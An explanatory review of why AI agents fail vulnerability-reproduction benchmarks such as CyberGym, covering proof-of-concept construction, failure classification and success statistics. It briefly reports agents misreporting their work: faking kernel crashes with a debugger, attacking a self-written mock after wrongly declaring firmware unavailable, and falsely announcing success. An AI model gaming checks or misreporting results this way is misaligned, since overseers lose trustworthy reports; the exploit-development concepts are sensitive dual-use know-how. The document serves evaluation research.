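# Why AI agents fail on vulnerability-reproduction benchmarks

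## What vulnerability-reproduction benchmarks ask of an agent

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended, such as leak data or run the attacker's code. A reported flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The entry describes the flaw in a few sentences, often without demonstrating it. Reproducing a vulnerability means creating a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the flaw in the affected version of the software. Depending on the software, the PoC can be an input file, a web request or a small program.

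Defenders reproduce flaws to learn which of their systems are exposed and which fixes to install first. Attackers can use the same work, because a fix can take a long time to reach everyone who runs the software. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), puts the usual delay at dozens of days, and in some cases at more than half a year. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw by hand, and much longer when nobody has published a usable proof of concept (PoC).

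Researchers now have AI agents reproduce old software flaws, and several groups have turned collections of these flaws into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read files and try again. The software that lets the model do this is called the scaffold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the scaffold as what handles the inputs, coordinates the model's tool calls and returns the results. Many papers use "harness" for the same thing, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how such terms have blurred together in the field.

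A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. The outcome is separate from this record. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

### From a report to a working PoC

The agent first has to get the affected version of the software, which may be years old. For open-source software, it retrieves the right commit, a recorded change in the project's history. For a home router, it finds and unpacks the manufacturer's firmware image, the bundle of software that runs on the device.

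Then someone has to build the software and run it. Building turns source code into an executable program, and it relies on compilers and libraries that have since changed. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo et al., 2026) reports that 63% of the old vulnerable versions in its comparison failed to build because of changed dependencies, build scripts that no longer worked, or more unusual problems that existing tools do not handle. A web application may also need a database, a configuration and a user account. Router firmware is often built for a different kind of processor than the researcher's machine has, so it has to run in an emulator.

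Once the program is running, the agent has to locate the flaw. In CyberGym, the median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. The median description of the flaw is 24 words long, and the median fix changes seven lines. After finding the faulty function, the agent must work out which input reaches it by tracing the path from where the program reads data to the faulty line and identifying the conditions the data must meet along the way. It then crafts such an input, runs the program on it, and confirms that the input triggered this flaw and not another.

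*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of flaws in routers, cameras and other connected devices, describes these steps as strictly sequential, so that an early failure blocks every later step. This is true of the workflow as a whole, but within it agents tend to alternate for a while between reading code and trying inputs that fail.

### Memory errors and input constraints

The largest of these benchmarks focus on memory errors, which arise mainly in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory. An invented image format, LAMP, can serve as an example. Every LAMP file starts with the letters L, A, M, P, a file signature (or "magic bytes") that lets a program recognize the format. After the signature, the file has a length field, which gives the length of the picture's title, then the title itself and the picture. The file ends with a checksum, a number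 computed from all the bytes before it, which lets a program reject damaged files.

Suppose a viewer for LAMP files reserves 32 bytes of memory for the title, then copies in as many bytes as the length field states without checking that they fit. A 40-byte title makes the viewer write eight bytes past the end of the reserved space. This is an out-of-bounds access, and it overwrites whatever was stored next to the title.

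Few files trigger the flaw, even though it can be described in one sentence, because a file has to pass every check the program makes and still contain the one error those checks miss. Random bytes fail the signature check. If the viewer verifies the checksum before copying the title, a file with an oversized title and an outdated checksum never reaches the copying step. A file whose length field is 40 but which ends after ten bytes may only produce a truncated-file error.

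Real formats are just as strict. In one CyberGym task, the code reads files in MNG, an animated-image format. The PoC needs a valid signature and a certain record that is shorter than five bytes but not empty, because the code skips empty records.

In a use-after-free, a program uses memory it has already released. Suppose a LAMP file can carry instructions to delete a layer of the picture and to draw a layer. The viewer releases a deleted layer's memory but keeps the old address, so a later instruction to draw that layer makes the viewer use memory that may now hold something else. Each instruction is harmless alone, but running them in this order causes the error. Pu and colleagues class out-of-bounds accesses as spatial errors, which mostly require tracking the size and bounds of one object. Use-after-free is a temporal error, and analyzing it requires following an object's lifetime across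 different parts of the program.

The mix of out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors differs considerably between benchmarks. Of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, 574 crash with an overflow on the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs) and 118 with a use-after-free there. Of the 100 kernel flaws that Pu and colleagues collected, 82 are use-after-free errors or the closely related double-free, in which a program releases the same memory twice, and only 16 are out-of-bounds accesses.

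### Where the tasks come from

A program that writes eight bytes too far often keeps running. Sanitizers expose such errors through checks that a compiler adds at risky points in the program, such as memory accesses. When a check fails, the sanitizer stops the program and prints a report. The report includes a crash trace, which lists the chain of functions that were active at that moment, with file names and line numbers. A script can easily detect a sanitizer crash, so sanitizers give benchmarks a convenient way to check whether an agent has reproduced a vulnerability.

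They are also routinely used with fuzzing, an automated testing method that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for errors. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. According to Wang and colleagues, it has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. OSS-Fuzz generates an input that triggers each vulnerability, so a benchmark built on it starts with a known good answer for every task.

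ARVO, a dataset by Mei and colleagues, makes 6,138 of these old findings runnable again. It packages each one as two container images, which are frozen copies of a program and everything it needs to run. One image holds the software before the fix, and the other holds it after. CyberGym takes 1,368 of its tasks from ARVO.

Benchmark builders filter out some flaws before any agent starts, so counts of agent failures leave out much of the software that is hardest to build. The ARVO pipeline reproduced 81% of the flaws it attempted, and the rest never entered the dataset. Pu and colleagues kept only cases with a fix in the main Linux repository and a vulnerable kernel that boots in their setup, which left 100 of 116.

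### The before-and-after test

A crash alone doesn't show that a PoC triggers the intended flaw, since a large program may contain many others. CyberGym therefore runs each PoC twice with sanitizers on, once on the version just before the fix and once on the version just after. The PoC passes if the earlier version crashes and the later one does not. If both crash, the input probably triggered a different flaw that the fix didn't address. In the LAMP example, the fix would compare the length field with 32, so a file with a 40-byte title would crash the old viewer, but the new one would reject it.

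The test assumes that the fix is complete. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases where it was not, and in those cases they moved the "after" version forward to the first one that fully removes the flaw. The test also assumes that the fix concerns a single flaw, so they filtered out commits that repair several. Finally, the test does not distinguish a lucky guess from a PoC built on real understanding.

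The agent gets feedback on only half of the test. It can submit a PoC to a server and see the output of the unfixed program, and its instructions are to stop once that program crashes. It can therefore stop on the wrong crash without any sign of a mistake.

Other studies judge success differently. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has the agent find a flaw, trigger it and write the fix, so the agent itself produces the "after" version. Any sanitizer crash counts at the PoC stage, and a final diagnostic check determines whether the agent triggered the recorded flaw or a different one. Pu and colleagues count any kernel crash, reasoning that a program running outside the kernel can crash it only through a kernel flaw. They also manually checked their main model's successes, and they reject crashes that an agent faked with a debugger.

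Web flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, don't necessarily crash anything. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) manually confirmed successes on their 80 cases. The evidence that He and colleagues accept depends on the flaw: a crash for a buffer overflow, the effect of an injected command for command injection, or access without a login for an authentication bypass. The evidence must come from the device's real software, and an agent gets no credit for triggering the flaw in an imitation it wrote itself.

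### What the agent starts with

The benchmarks differ most in how much of the workflow their makers have already completed. He et al. distinguish "post-environment" tasks, in which the agent receives a prepared target, from "pre-environment" tasks, in which it must first reconstruct the target. The table gives the details, with "patch" meaning the code change that fixed the flaw.

| Benchmark and task | Source code | Built program | Description | Crash trace | Patch | Running service |
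|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 0 | Yes | Yes, on a server | No | No | No | Not needed |
| CyberGym, level 1 (main task) | Yes | Yes, on a server | Yes | No | No | Not needed |
| CyberGym, level 2 | Yes | Yes, on a server | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| CyberGym, level 3 | Yes, before and after the fix | Yes, on a server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end | Yes | Build environment and script | No | No | No | Not needed |
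| Pu and colleagues, kernel | Yes | Yes, a bootable kernel | Commit message | No | Yes | Virtual machine |
| Liu and colleagues, web: setup | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, web: locating the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, web: writing the PoC | Yes | Yes | Exact file and line | No | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, web: end to end | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
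| ReproBench | No | No | CVE number only | No | No | No |

A "No" often marks work that the agent has to do itself and can therefore fail at. In the kernel study, the agent cannot fail at building the kernel, because a fixed script has already built the version one commit before the fix. In ReproBench, it can fail at any step, starting with finding the firmware. CyberGym-E2E also has a patch-only task, which involves no reproduction because the agent is given the PoC and the crash log and only has to write a fix.

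The commit messages in the kernel study vary in how much they reveal, from eight that give concrete steps for triggering the flaw to 13 that do not acknowledge a triggerable problem. The kernel study and CyberGym-E2E forbid agents from looking things up online, whereas a ReproBench run cannot succeed without internet access.

The limits on a run also differ. Wang and colleagues mostly allow 100 steps. Liu and colleagues stop an end-to-end web run after one hour or $5, and Shi and colleagues use standard limits of 90 minutes and $10. Pu and colleagues allow ten hours and don't cap cost.

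### Why the cause of a failure matters

A failed run scores zero on a pass-or-fail benchmark, whatever the cause. In an environment failure, the software never builds or never starts. In a tool-use failure, the agent picks the wrong tool, operates it badly or ignores its output. A run can also fail because the agent runs out of time, money or context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In a security-reasoning failure, the agent misunderstands the flaw, the path to it or the conditions the input must meet.

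Getting old software to build and reading error messages are everyday programming work. If most failures happen there, scores should rise as general coding skill improves, even without progress on security itself. Better coding skill may not raise scores if most failures come from security reasoning.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect a gap between the two skills. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark in which agents resolve reported issues in open-source projects, often calls for a local change to the code, whereas a PoC has to reach the flaw from the program's entry point. The skills overlap, though, since good programmers also follow data through large codebases, and a model that improves at programming may well improve at this too.

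The cause of a failure also affects how reassuring a low score is. Wang and colleagues note that the Claude, Kimi and GLM system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, use CyberGym as a cybersecurity evaluation. If an agent fails because a library will not install, a person can install it once for all later attempts. If the agent fails because it doesn't understand the flaw, a person can help only if they already understand it themselves.

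## How a failed run is assigned a cause

To explain a low score, researchers label each failed run with a cause. The label depends on the list of causes they use and on how they choose between them. Four groups cover problems that arose while the agent worked: environment, tool-use, resource and security-reasoning failures. Environment failures include running software in the wrong version or configuration. A fifth group, benchmark faults, covers runs that score as failures because the task or its grader is defective. The table gives an example of each from the invented LAMP viewer.

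| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment failure | The viewer doesn't compile because a library it needs has changed |
| Tool-use failure | The agent tests its file with a mistyped command and overlooks the error message |
| Resource failure | The agent is still computing the checksum when its time ends |
| Security-reasoning failure | The agent writes a 40-byte title but sets the length field to 10, so the viewer copies only ten bytes |
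| Benchmark fault | The "fixed" viewer still has the flaw, so a correct file crashes both versions and fails |

Benchmark faults are easy to miss because the agent may have done everything right. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of tests where agents operate websites and desktop software, attributed seven recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks. Some tasks depended on search engines that no longer worked, and one was impossible on the virtual machine supplied with the benchmark.

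Defects can also turn failures into successes. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of Qwen models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks. For two of the tasks the reference PoC is an empty file, so almost any input passes, and the agents passed in 68 of 72 runs. A count of failures leaves out those 68 runs, even if the agent understood little about the vulnerability.

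### Runs that fit more than one group

A run that ends at its time limit may have failed for a reason that more time would not fix. For example, an agent may try inputs more or less at random until its budget runs out. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a similar run. The agent had the right structure for its file within a minute, but it then submitted 243 different files with the same wrong first byte in the signature, so the program rejected each one before reaching the flaw. The server's output did not indicate why, and from the 18th file until the two-hour limit, the agent repeated the same reasoning word for word.

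The 243-file run is best described as a security-reasoning failure, since a valid signature is one of the conditions the input must meet. That stretches the word "security" somewhat, because the agent got a detail of a file format wrong. The run could also be called a resource failure because time ran out, or a tool-use failure because the agent never inspected its own file. In a different run on the same task, an agent submitted 27 files with the same mistake, then looked at the bytes and succeeded with the 28th.

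The time limit does matter in other runs. On the two hardest tasks, all six runs of one model hit the limit. When García-Carrasco and colleagues served a compressed version of the same model, which produced text nearly twice as fast, three of six runs succeeded. Two of those three would not have finished within the limit at the slower speed. However, the researchers caution that their design can't fully separate a difference in ability from a difference in time budget.

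A missing login token is harder to classify. Websites issue this token after login to recognize the user, and when a web flaw sits behind a login page, the application refuses any request without it. The refusals look the same no matter why the token is missing, so a reader has to check the earlier steps of the run to find the cause. The run is an environment failure if setting up the application included creating a user account and the agent never did so. It is a tool-use failure if the agent logged in but left the token out of its requests, and a resource failure if the agent lost the token when early parts of the run dropped out of its context. If the agent never realized that the flaw lies behind a login, it misunderstood the path to the flaw.

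Some agents build an imitation of the vulnerable software, called a mock, and trigger the flaw there. He et al. describe a run on a NETGEAR router in which the agent gathered correct facts about the flaw, then declared the firmware unavailable without trying to download it. It wrote a small Python server to attack instead. The scorer labelled this a failure to acquire firmware and added "simulation substitution" as a second label. Under the five groups, it counts as an environment failure because the real software never ran. A working mock is weak evidence that the agent understood the real flaw, since the agent wrote the mock's flaw itself.

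### Reading trajectories

The most direct way to find the cause of a failed run is to read its trajectory and see where the agent's reasoning stopped matching what its tools returned.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, did this for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a whole system to find its weaknesses. They took 200 failed trajectories, 40 from each of five agent systems. Two researchers labelled them independently, making up categories as they read, and settled their differences by discussion. They then sorted the categories into two types:

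- **Type A, capability gaps (42%).** The agent has the right idea but can't carry it out. Missing tools and incorrect syntax account for 26%, and misread output and gaps in knowledge for 16%.
- **Type B, complexity barriers (58%).** The agent has adequate tools, as its earlier successful commands show, but plans badly or loses track. Forgotten context accounts for 18%, committing too early to one line of attack for 16%, a poor balance between exploring and attacking for 12%, and failure to link steps into a chain for 12%.

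The split separates execution problems from deeper planning problems, but it doesn't correspond to the five groups. Forgotten context is closer to a resource failure than to a misunderstanding, and a knowledge gap may concern a tool or the vulnerability itself. The 58% therefore doesn't measure the share of failures that come from not understanding security.

Two careful readers can also disagree. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce:

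κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond what chance would produce. If two readers agree on 70% of runs and chance would give 40%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators per run marked the step that caused the failure in each of 486 failed trajectories. Kappa was 0.91 on tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120. CyberGym runs can last 100 steps, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to them. Annotators who agree on the step can still disagree about why the agent took it.

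Reading hundreds of long trajectories is slow, so researchers often use a language model to do it. In *Favia*, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) studied agents that look for the commit that fixed a given CVE, a task related to reproduction. They used gpt-oss-120b to sort each wrong answer into one of eight categories. On their more realistic dataset, it attributed 58.7% of wrong answers to superficial resemblance between the commit and the CVE, and 29.8% to misreading the CVE. However, the model was given only the agent's task, reasoning and tool calls, without the tools' outputs. It could not check directly whether a search had returned the wrong file, so it was better placed to detect bad reasoning than tool problems.

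*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested how well models find errors in 311 runs of a text-game agent. Each run was 30 steps long, and the makers of a benchmark had planted one error in it at a known step. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 named the right step in 56% to 59% of runs, which is far better than guessing. Newer models may do better.

High scores on tests with planted errors also need scrutiny, because planting an error leaves traces in the wording. A simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found all 311 planted errors in one benchmark. On a second benchmark, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall. The classifier was right on 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Failures in vulnerability reproduction are natural, so a labeller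 that does well on planted errors may still label these failures badly.

A trajectory records only what happened, so no reader can tell from it whether the run would have succeeded if the agent had avoided a given mistake.

### Charging the earliest blocker

Researchers who want one label per run can use the earliest-blocker rule, as He and colleagues do, and assign each failed run to the first stage that stopped it. The shares then add up to 100%, and nobody has to guess what would have happened later. However, the rule gives no information about the stages a run never reached, so the results can be very misleading.

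Suppose reproduction has three independent stages. An agent sets up the software 50% of the time, locates the flaw 60% of the time and triggers it 30% of the time. Of 100 runs, 50 get through setup, 30 of those locate the flaw, and 9 of those trigger it. The other 91 fail.

| Stage | Success rate | Failures charged to it | Share of the 91 failures | Successes if this stage never failed | Gain over 9 |
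|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 50% | 50 | 55% | 18 | 9 |
| Location | 60% | 20 | 22% | 15 | 6 |
| Triggering | 30% | 21 | 23% | 30 | 21 |

Setup is the main problem by a wide margin under the earliest-blocker rule, but perfect triggering would add more successful runs than perfect setup. If setup always worked, 100 runs would reach the next stage, 60 would locate the flaw and 18 would trigger it, a gain of 9. If triggering always worked, the gain would be 21.

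The three gains add up to only 36 of the 91 failed runs because the other 55 would fail at more than one stage, 41 of them at two stages and 14 at all three. Setup stops 50 runs, but 41 of those would fail at a later stage even if setup were perfect. The 21 runs charged to triggering have passed every other stage, so all of them would succeed with perfect triggering. Fixing two stages together therefore recovers more runs than the sum of their separate gains. With both perfect setup and perfect triggering, 60 runs would succeed, a gain of 51, whereas the separate gains add up to 30.

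Overall success is the product of the three rates, so perfecting a stage with success rate *p* multiplies the number of successes by 1/*p*. Perfecting the weakest stage therefore gives the largest gain, wherever it comes in the sequence. The earliest-blocker count, however, is biased toward earlier stages.

The stages of a real run are rarely independent. If the software that is hardest to set up also has the flaws that are hardest to trigger, eliminating setup failures would gain fewer than 9 successful runs.

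### Experiments on the cause

Researchers can test each later stage separately by giving the agent a finished version of everything before it. Liu and colleagues do this for web flaws. In the invented example, such tests would measure the 30% rate at triggering directly, on all tasks rather than only those where the agent got that far by itself. They don't measure how well an agent copes with its own half-finished work from earlier stages, and multiplying the separate rates to predict a full run assumes that the stages are independent.

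An alternative is to leave the run whole and record which checkpoints the agent reaches. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network task in which an agent has to find a piece of information and use it much later. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the task in 5 of 15 runs. It found the information in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of those, so nine of the ten failures happened before it had anything to remember. The overall success rate alone could suggest poor memory. The weakness of checkpoints is that the runs that reach a late one may be the easy or lucky ones.

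In an ablation, researchers remove one tool or piece of information and measure how far success drops, as Pu and colleagues do with their kernel agent. This shows what the agent's successes depend on, though a small drop may only mean that the agent found a substitute. Ablation is much less useful for explaining runs that fail with every tool in place.

The size of the drop also depends on what other help the agent has. With perfect help at every stage, the three-stage agent would always succeed. Removing its help with setup would lower its success rate by 50 percentage points, while giving the same help to the unaided agent would raise its success rate by only 9.

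Researchers come closest to testing a cause when they fix one thing in a failed run and count how many runs recover. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a model reads the failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The environment is reset to just before that step, the new action replaces the old one, and the agent continues on its own. The score is the share of several such replays that complete the task. In *CausalFlow* (2026), some repaired runs can't be executed, so a model predicts their outcome. This is weaker evidence because the repaired run never took place.

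Recovered runs still need a comparison group, because agents behave differently each time and some would have succeeded on a second try. Shao and colleagues suspected that Gemini 2.5 Flash was confusing two kinds of network service. They gave some runs a hint about which was which, without revealing where the information was, and gave others a message of equal length with no useful content. With the hint, 83 of 87 runs found the information (95.4%), compared with 57 of 87 with the useless message (65.5%). The hint helped, but about two-thirds of the runs would have succeeded without it.

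The result did not hold for a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint lowered the share of its runs that found the information from 98.9% to 79.1%. Of all the runs that found it, only 36.1% finished the task. A cause established for one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

Repair can also show that fixing the labelled cause rescues fewer runs than the label suggested. Deng and colleagues report that 68% of failures on their short web tasks were of the kind that better tooling resolves. When they gave one of the five systems the missing tool documentation, its success on those tasks rose from 27% to 38%, which recovers only about 15% of the tasks it had failed. The two figures cover different sets of runs, and documentation is only one part of tooling, so they don't necessarily conflict. Still, the gap is what one would expect if many failed runs have a second problem behind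 the first. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows for this in its definition of a faulty step, which doesn't require that correcting the step be enough to save the run.

### Which runs are counted

The same failures can give very different percentages depending on which runs are counted in the total. In the three-stage example, the 21 triggering failures are 21% of all runs, 23% of failed runs and 70% of the runs that reached triggering. He et al. report percentages of all 450 runs, including successes, while Deng et al. report percentages of failures only.

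Failure percentages can also mislead when the total number of failures changes. Deng and colleagues report that a planning aid cut the Type B rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged at 42%. The new rates add up to only 69%, so they can't both be shares of the remaining failures. If they are shares of the original failures, Type A now makes up about 61% of the remaining failures, although the number of Type A failures is the same.

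Researchers also have to decide how to count runs that failed because of their own equipment. Shao et al. kept these separate from task failures. Five were in the group with the useless message, so the researchers recalculated the result as if all five had found the information, then as if none had, and the conclusion held both times. Published figures don't always allow this kind of check. He et al. list 15 infrastructure failures but also report that 81 runs left no trace because of provider errors, timeouts and similar problems, so at least 66 of those runs must have been labeled as something else.

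The choice of tasks matters even more. Type A made up 68% of failures on the short web tasks that Deng and colleagues used, while Type B made up 79% on a network where an attack takes five to ten steps. With the same agents, Type A would make up about 56% of failures in a sample with three short tasks for every long one, and about 33% in a sample with three long tasks for every short one.

Small samples also add noise. Even in a simple random sample of 200 failures, a share of 42% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the margin is about 15 points for the 40 trajectories from a single system. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task can also fail for different reasons or succeed. The model that submitted 243 wrongly signed files in one run solved the same task in another run with its eighth file.

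## CyberGym success rates by input length, hints and reasoning effort

CyberGym has the largest set of runs for studying which tasks agents fail. Its 1,507 flaws come from 188 projects, and agents start with the vulnerable program already built. Because agents have so little to set up, most failures should come from tool use, resources or security reasoning.

The detailed results date from 2025 and no longer reflect what agents can do. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 11.9%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 version reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full benchmark, and several systems have since passed 80%. The older results are still useful because the researchers varied the hints, the scaffold and the amount of reasoning separately, whereas developers of newer models mostly publish a single score.

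Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for level 1, the main task. The scaffold is OpenHands, a general-purpose tool for coding agents, with a limit of 100 steps.

### Longer inputs

Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the length of the reference PoC, the input that OSS-Fuzz originally found, and compared success rates.

| Length of the reference PoC | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
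| Under 10 bytes | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 bytes | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 bytes | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bytes | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 bytes | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 bytes or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved more than half of the tasks with the shortest inputs, but only about 10% to 15% of those with inputs above 100 bytes. Tasks with these longer inputs make up 65.7% of the benchmark, so they largely determine the overall score.

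Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a long reference PoC usually means the program has complicated code for reading its input. On this account, a longer input generally has to meet more conditions. An agent can find a five-byte input by guessing, but it is unlikely to guess a LAMP file that passes every check and still overflows the space for the title.

The length of the reference PoC is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fuzzers make inputs through random changes, so a reference PoC may contain thousands of bytes that the crash doesn't need. The group with the shortest PoCs also includes the two tasks whose reference PoC is empty, where almost any file passes.

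Long files can also cause trouble that has little to do with understanding the flaw. Wang and colleagues limited each OpenHands reply to 2,048 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). An agent that types out a long file character by character runs into this limit, but it can avoid the problem by writing a short script to generate the file.

The limit can't explain most of the pattern, because the steepest drop comes between inputs of under 10 bytes and inputs of 10 to 99 bytes, which any model can write out. If size were the obstacle, success rates should keep falling as files get longer, but Claude Sonnet 4's rate barely changes above 100 bytes, even though the files grow a thousandfold. An agent can often avoid writing a long file from scratch by copying a sample from the project's tests and changing a small part of it, as GPT-4.1 did to solve a task about JPEG images.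 GPT-4.1's success rate does fall to 2.7% for the longest files, so size may have mattered more for the weaker model.

The kind of memory error made less difference than the length of the input. Among the ten most common crash types, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 10.6% (about 7 of 66 tasks) to 25.0% (about 13 of 52), and both extremes come from small groups. It solved 15.5% of the tasks with a heap use-after-free read and 17.9% of those with a heap out-of-bounds read. The gap is small even though use-after-free errors require extra analysis. Getting a valid input to the faulty code seems to have been difficult for both.

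### More information about the flaw

Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the same tasks at all four levels of information. Level 0 provides only the source code, and levels 1, 2 and 3 successively add the description, the crash trace and the fix. The table shows the success rates and some measurements of the agent's behavior.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3.5% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 17.1% |
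| Agent stopped early without success | 30% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Agent typed out an overlong PoC | 19% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| File searches per run | 31.7 | 30.1 | 22.1 | 27.2 |
| Failed file searches per run | 8.1 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 10.1 |

The extra information at level 3 nearly doubled the level 1 score, so finding the flaw was an obstacle. But GPT-4.1 still failed 83% of the tasks even when given the crash location and the developers' fix. Turning that information into a working input was the bigger problem for this model.

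The success rates give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4.1 located the flaw at level 1. Suppose an agent has to locate the flaw and then trigger it, and the level 3 hints make locating it certain. The triggering rate with those hints would then be 17.1%. If the hints didn't also help with triggering, the location rate at level 1 would be 9.4 / 17.1, or about 55%. The fix in those hints probably does help with triggering, because it often reveals which condition the old code failed to check. In that case, GPT-4.1 located the flaw in more than 55% of the level 1 tasks and triggered fewer than 17.1% of those it located.

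Some of the level 3 failures may have come from the agent stopping early, which it did in 26% of cases, or typing out an overlong PoC, which it did in 14%. Together, these account for at most 40 percentage points of the 83% failure rate, so at least half of the failed runs involved neither problem.

More information also gave the agent more to search. At level 3 it had two versions of the source code, and about 37% of its file searches failed, compared with 26% at level 1. Wang and colleagues say these searches used up some of the agent's limited steps. Still, the success rate rose at every level, so the benefit of the hints outweighed the extra searching.

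At level 0, the agent sometimes triggered the intended flaw without a description of it. GPT-4.1 did so in 5 (3.5%) of the 142 cases that became public after its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered the reports. This rate is a useful baseline for how often an agent finds the right crash while looking for any crash.

### More reasoning with the same tools

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high nearly tripled its score on a random subset of 300 tasks, from 7.7% to 22.0%. It solved about 23 tasks at minimal effort and 66 at high effort, a net gain of 43 out of the 277 it had failed at minimal effort. Both settings used the same scaffold, information and 100-step limit, but the high-effort runs could produce more text.

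The agent evidently already had the tools and information it needed for those 43 tasks, so a missing tool or a broken environment is unlikely to have caused its failures on them. It is less clear that security reasoning in particular improved, because a model that thinks longer may also read an error message more carefully or notice that it should generate a long file with a script.

The other models gained much less from thinking mode:

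| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the gain is about five tasks, which could easily be noise. Both Claude models had a thinking budget of only 2,048 tokens, so their small gains don't rule out a larger benefit from longer reasoning. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 still failed 78% of the tasks in the subset.

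### Different scaffolds and coding models

GPT-4.1's success rate varied little across four scaffolds, which suggests that poor tools did not cause most failures. Wang and colleagues ran the model in these scaffolds at an average cost of about $2 per task. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, which come from research on capture-the-flag contests (hacking puzzles with a hidden text to find), scored 7.2% and 9.0%. The two general coding scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenHands, scored 7.4% and 9.4%.

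The four scaffolds scored similarly but worked quite differently. OpenHands ran 178 commands per task on average, often chaining several together, while EnIGMA ran 59 and relied on its own helper scripts. They also solved different tasks, so at least one of the four succeeded on 18.4% of the benchmark, almost twice the best single result.

Wang and colleagues take the combined success rate of 18.4% as a sign that the scaffolds complement each other. Some of it must also be luck, since four attempts give a model more chances than one. The combined rate would have been about 29% if the four scaffolds had succeeded independently, and 9.4% if they had all solved the same tasks. The actual figure lies in between, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 could not solve many of the tasks in any scaffold and solved others only on some attempts. Running the same scaffold four times would have helped separate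 luck from real differences between scaffolds, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

A single failed run is weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. When running GPT-4.1, OpenHands failed on about half of the tasks that the model solved in at least one scaffold. Wang and colleagues also tried eleven models in OpenHands. The best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, but 27.2% were solved by at least one model.

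Three models trained specifically for software engineering scored only 2.0% (R2E-Gym-32B), 1.7% (OpenHands-LM-32B) and 0.1% (SWE-Gym-32B), despite strong results on SWE-bench. These scores fit the view that reproducing a flaw takes more than skill at fixing reported bugs, but they aren't strong evidence for it because all three models are fairly small. They may have been too weak for the benchmark, since even Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger general-purpose model, scored only 1.9%.

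### Failure patterns in the 2025 runs

Wang and colleagues describe several ways runs went wrong. Some agents spent all their steps on unproductive attempts. Others asked the user for information they could have found in the code, or printed such large files that the output filled their context. Agents also gave up early or wrongly announced success, typed out very long PoCs, and kept searching for files without finding anything useful.

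The paper gives rates for only two of these patterns. At level 1, GPT-4.1 stopped early without success in about 30% of cases and typed out overlong PoCs in 19%. Wang and colleagues don't separate agents that gave up from agents that wrongly declared success, and they don't report how often the two patterns occurred in the same run. Their categories don't cover all the failures, so the share that came from misunderstanding the flaw can't be calculated from the paper.

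The patterns also describe what an agent did rather than why it failed. In one early-stopping example, the flaw was in a function used by Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. The agent tried a few tiny files and later concluded that nothing in Wireshark calls the faulty function. It submitted ten megabytes of zeros, then ended the run at step 69 with a message that it was done. It had 31 steps left, but they probably wouldn't have helped, because it had already concluded that the flaw couldn't be reached.

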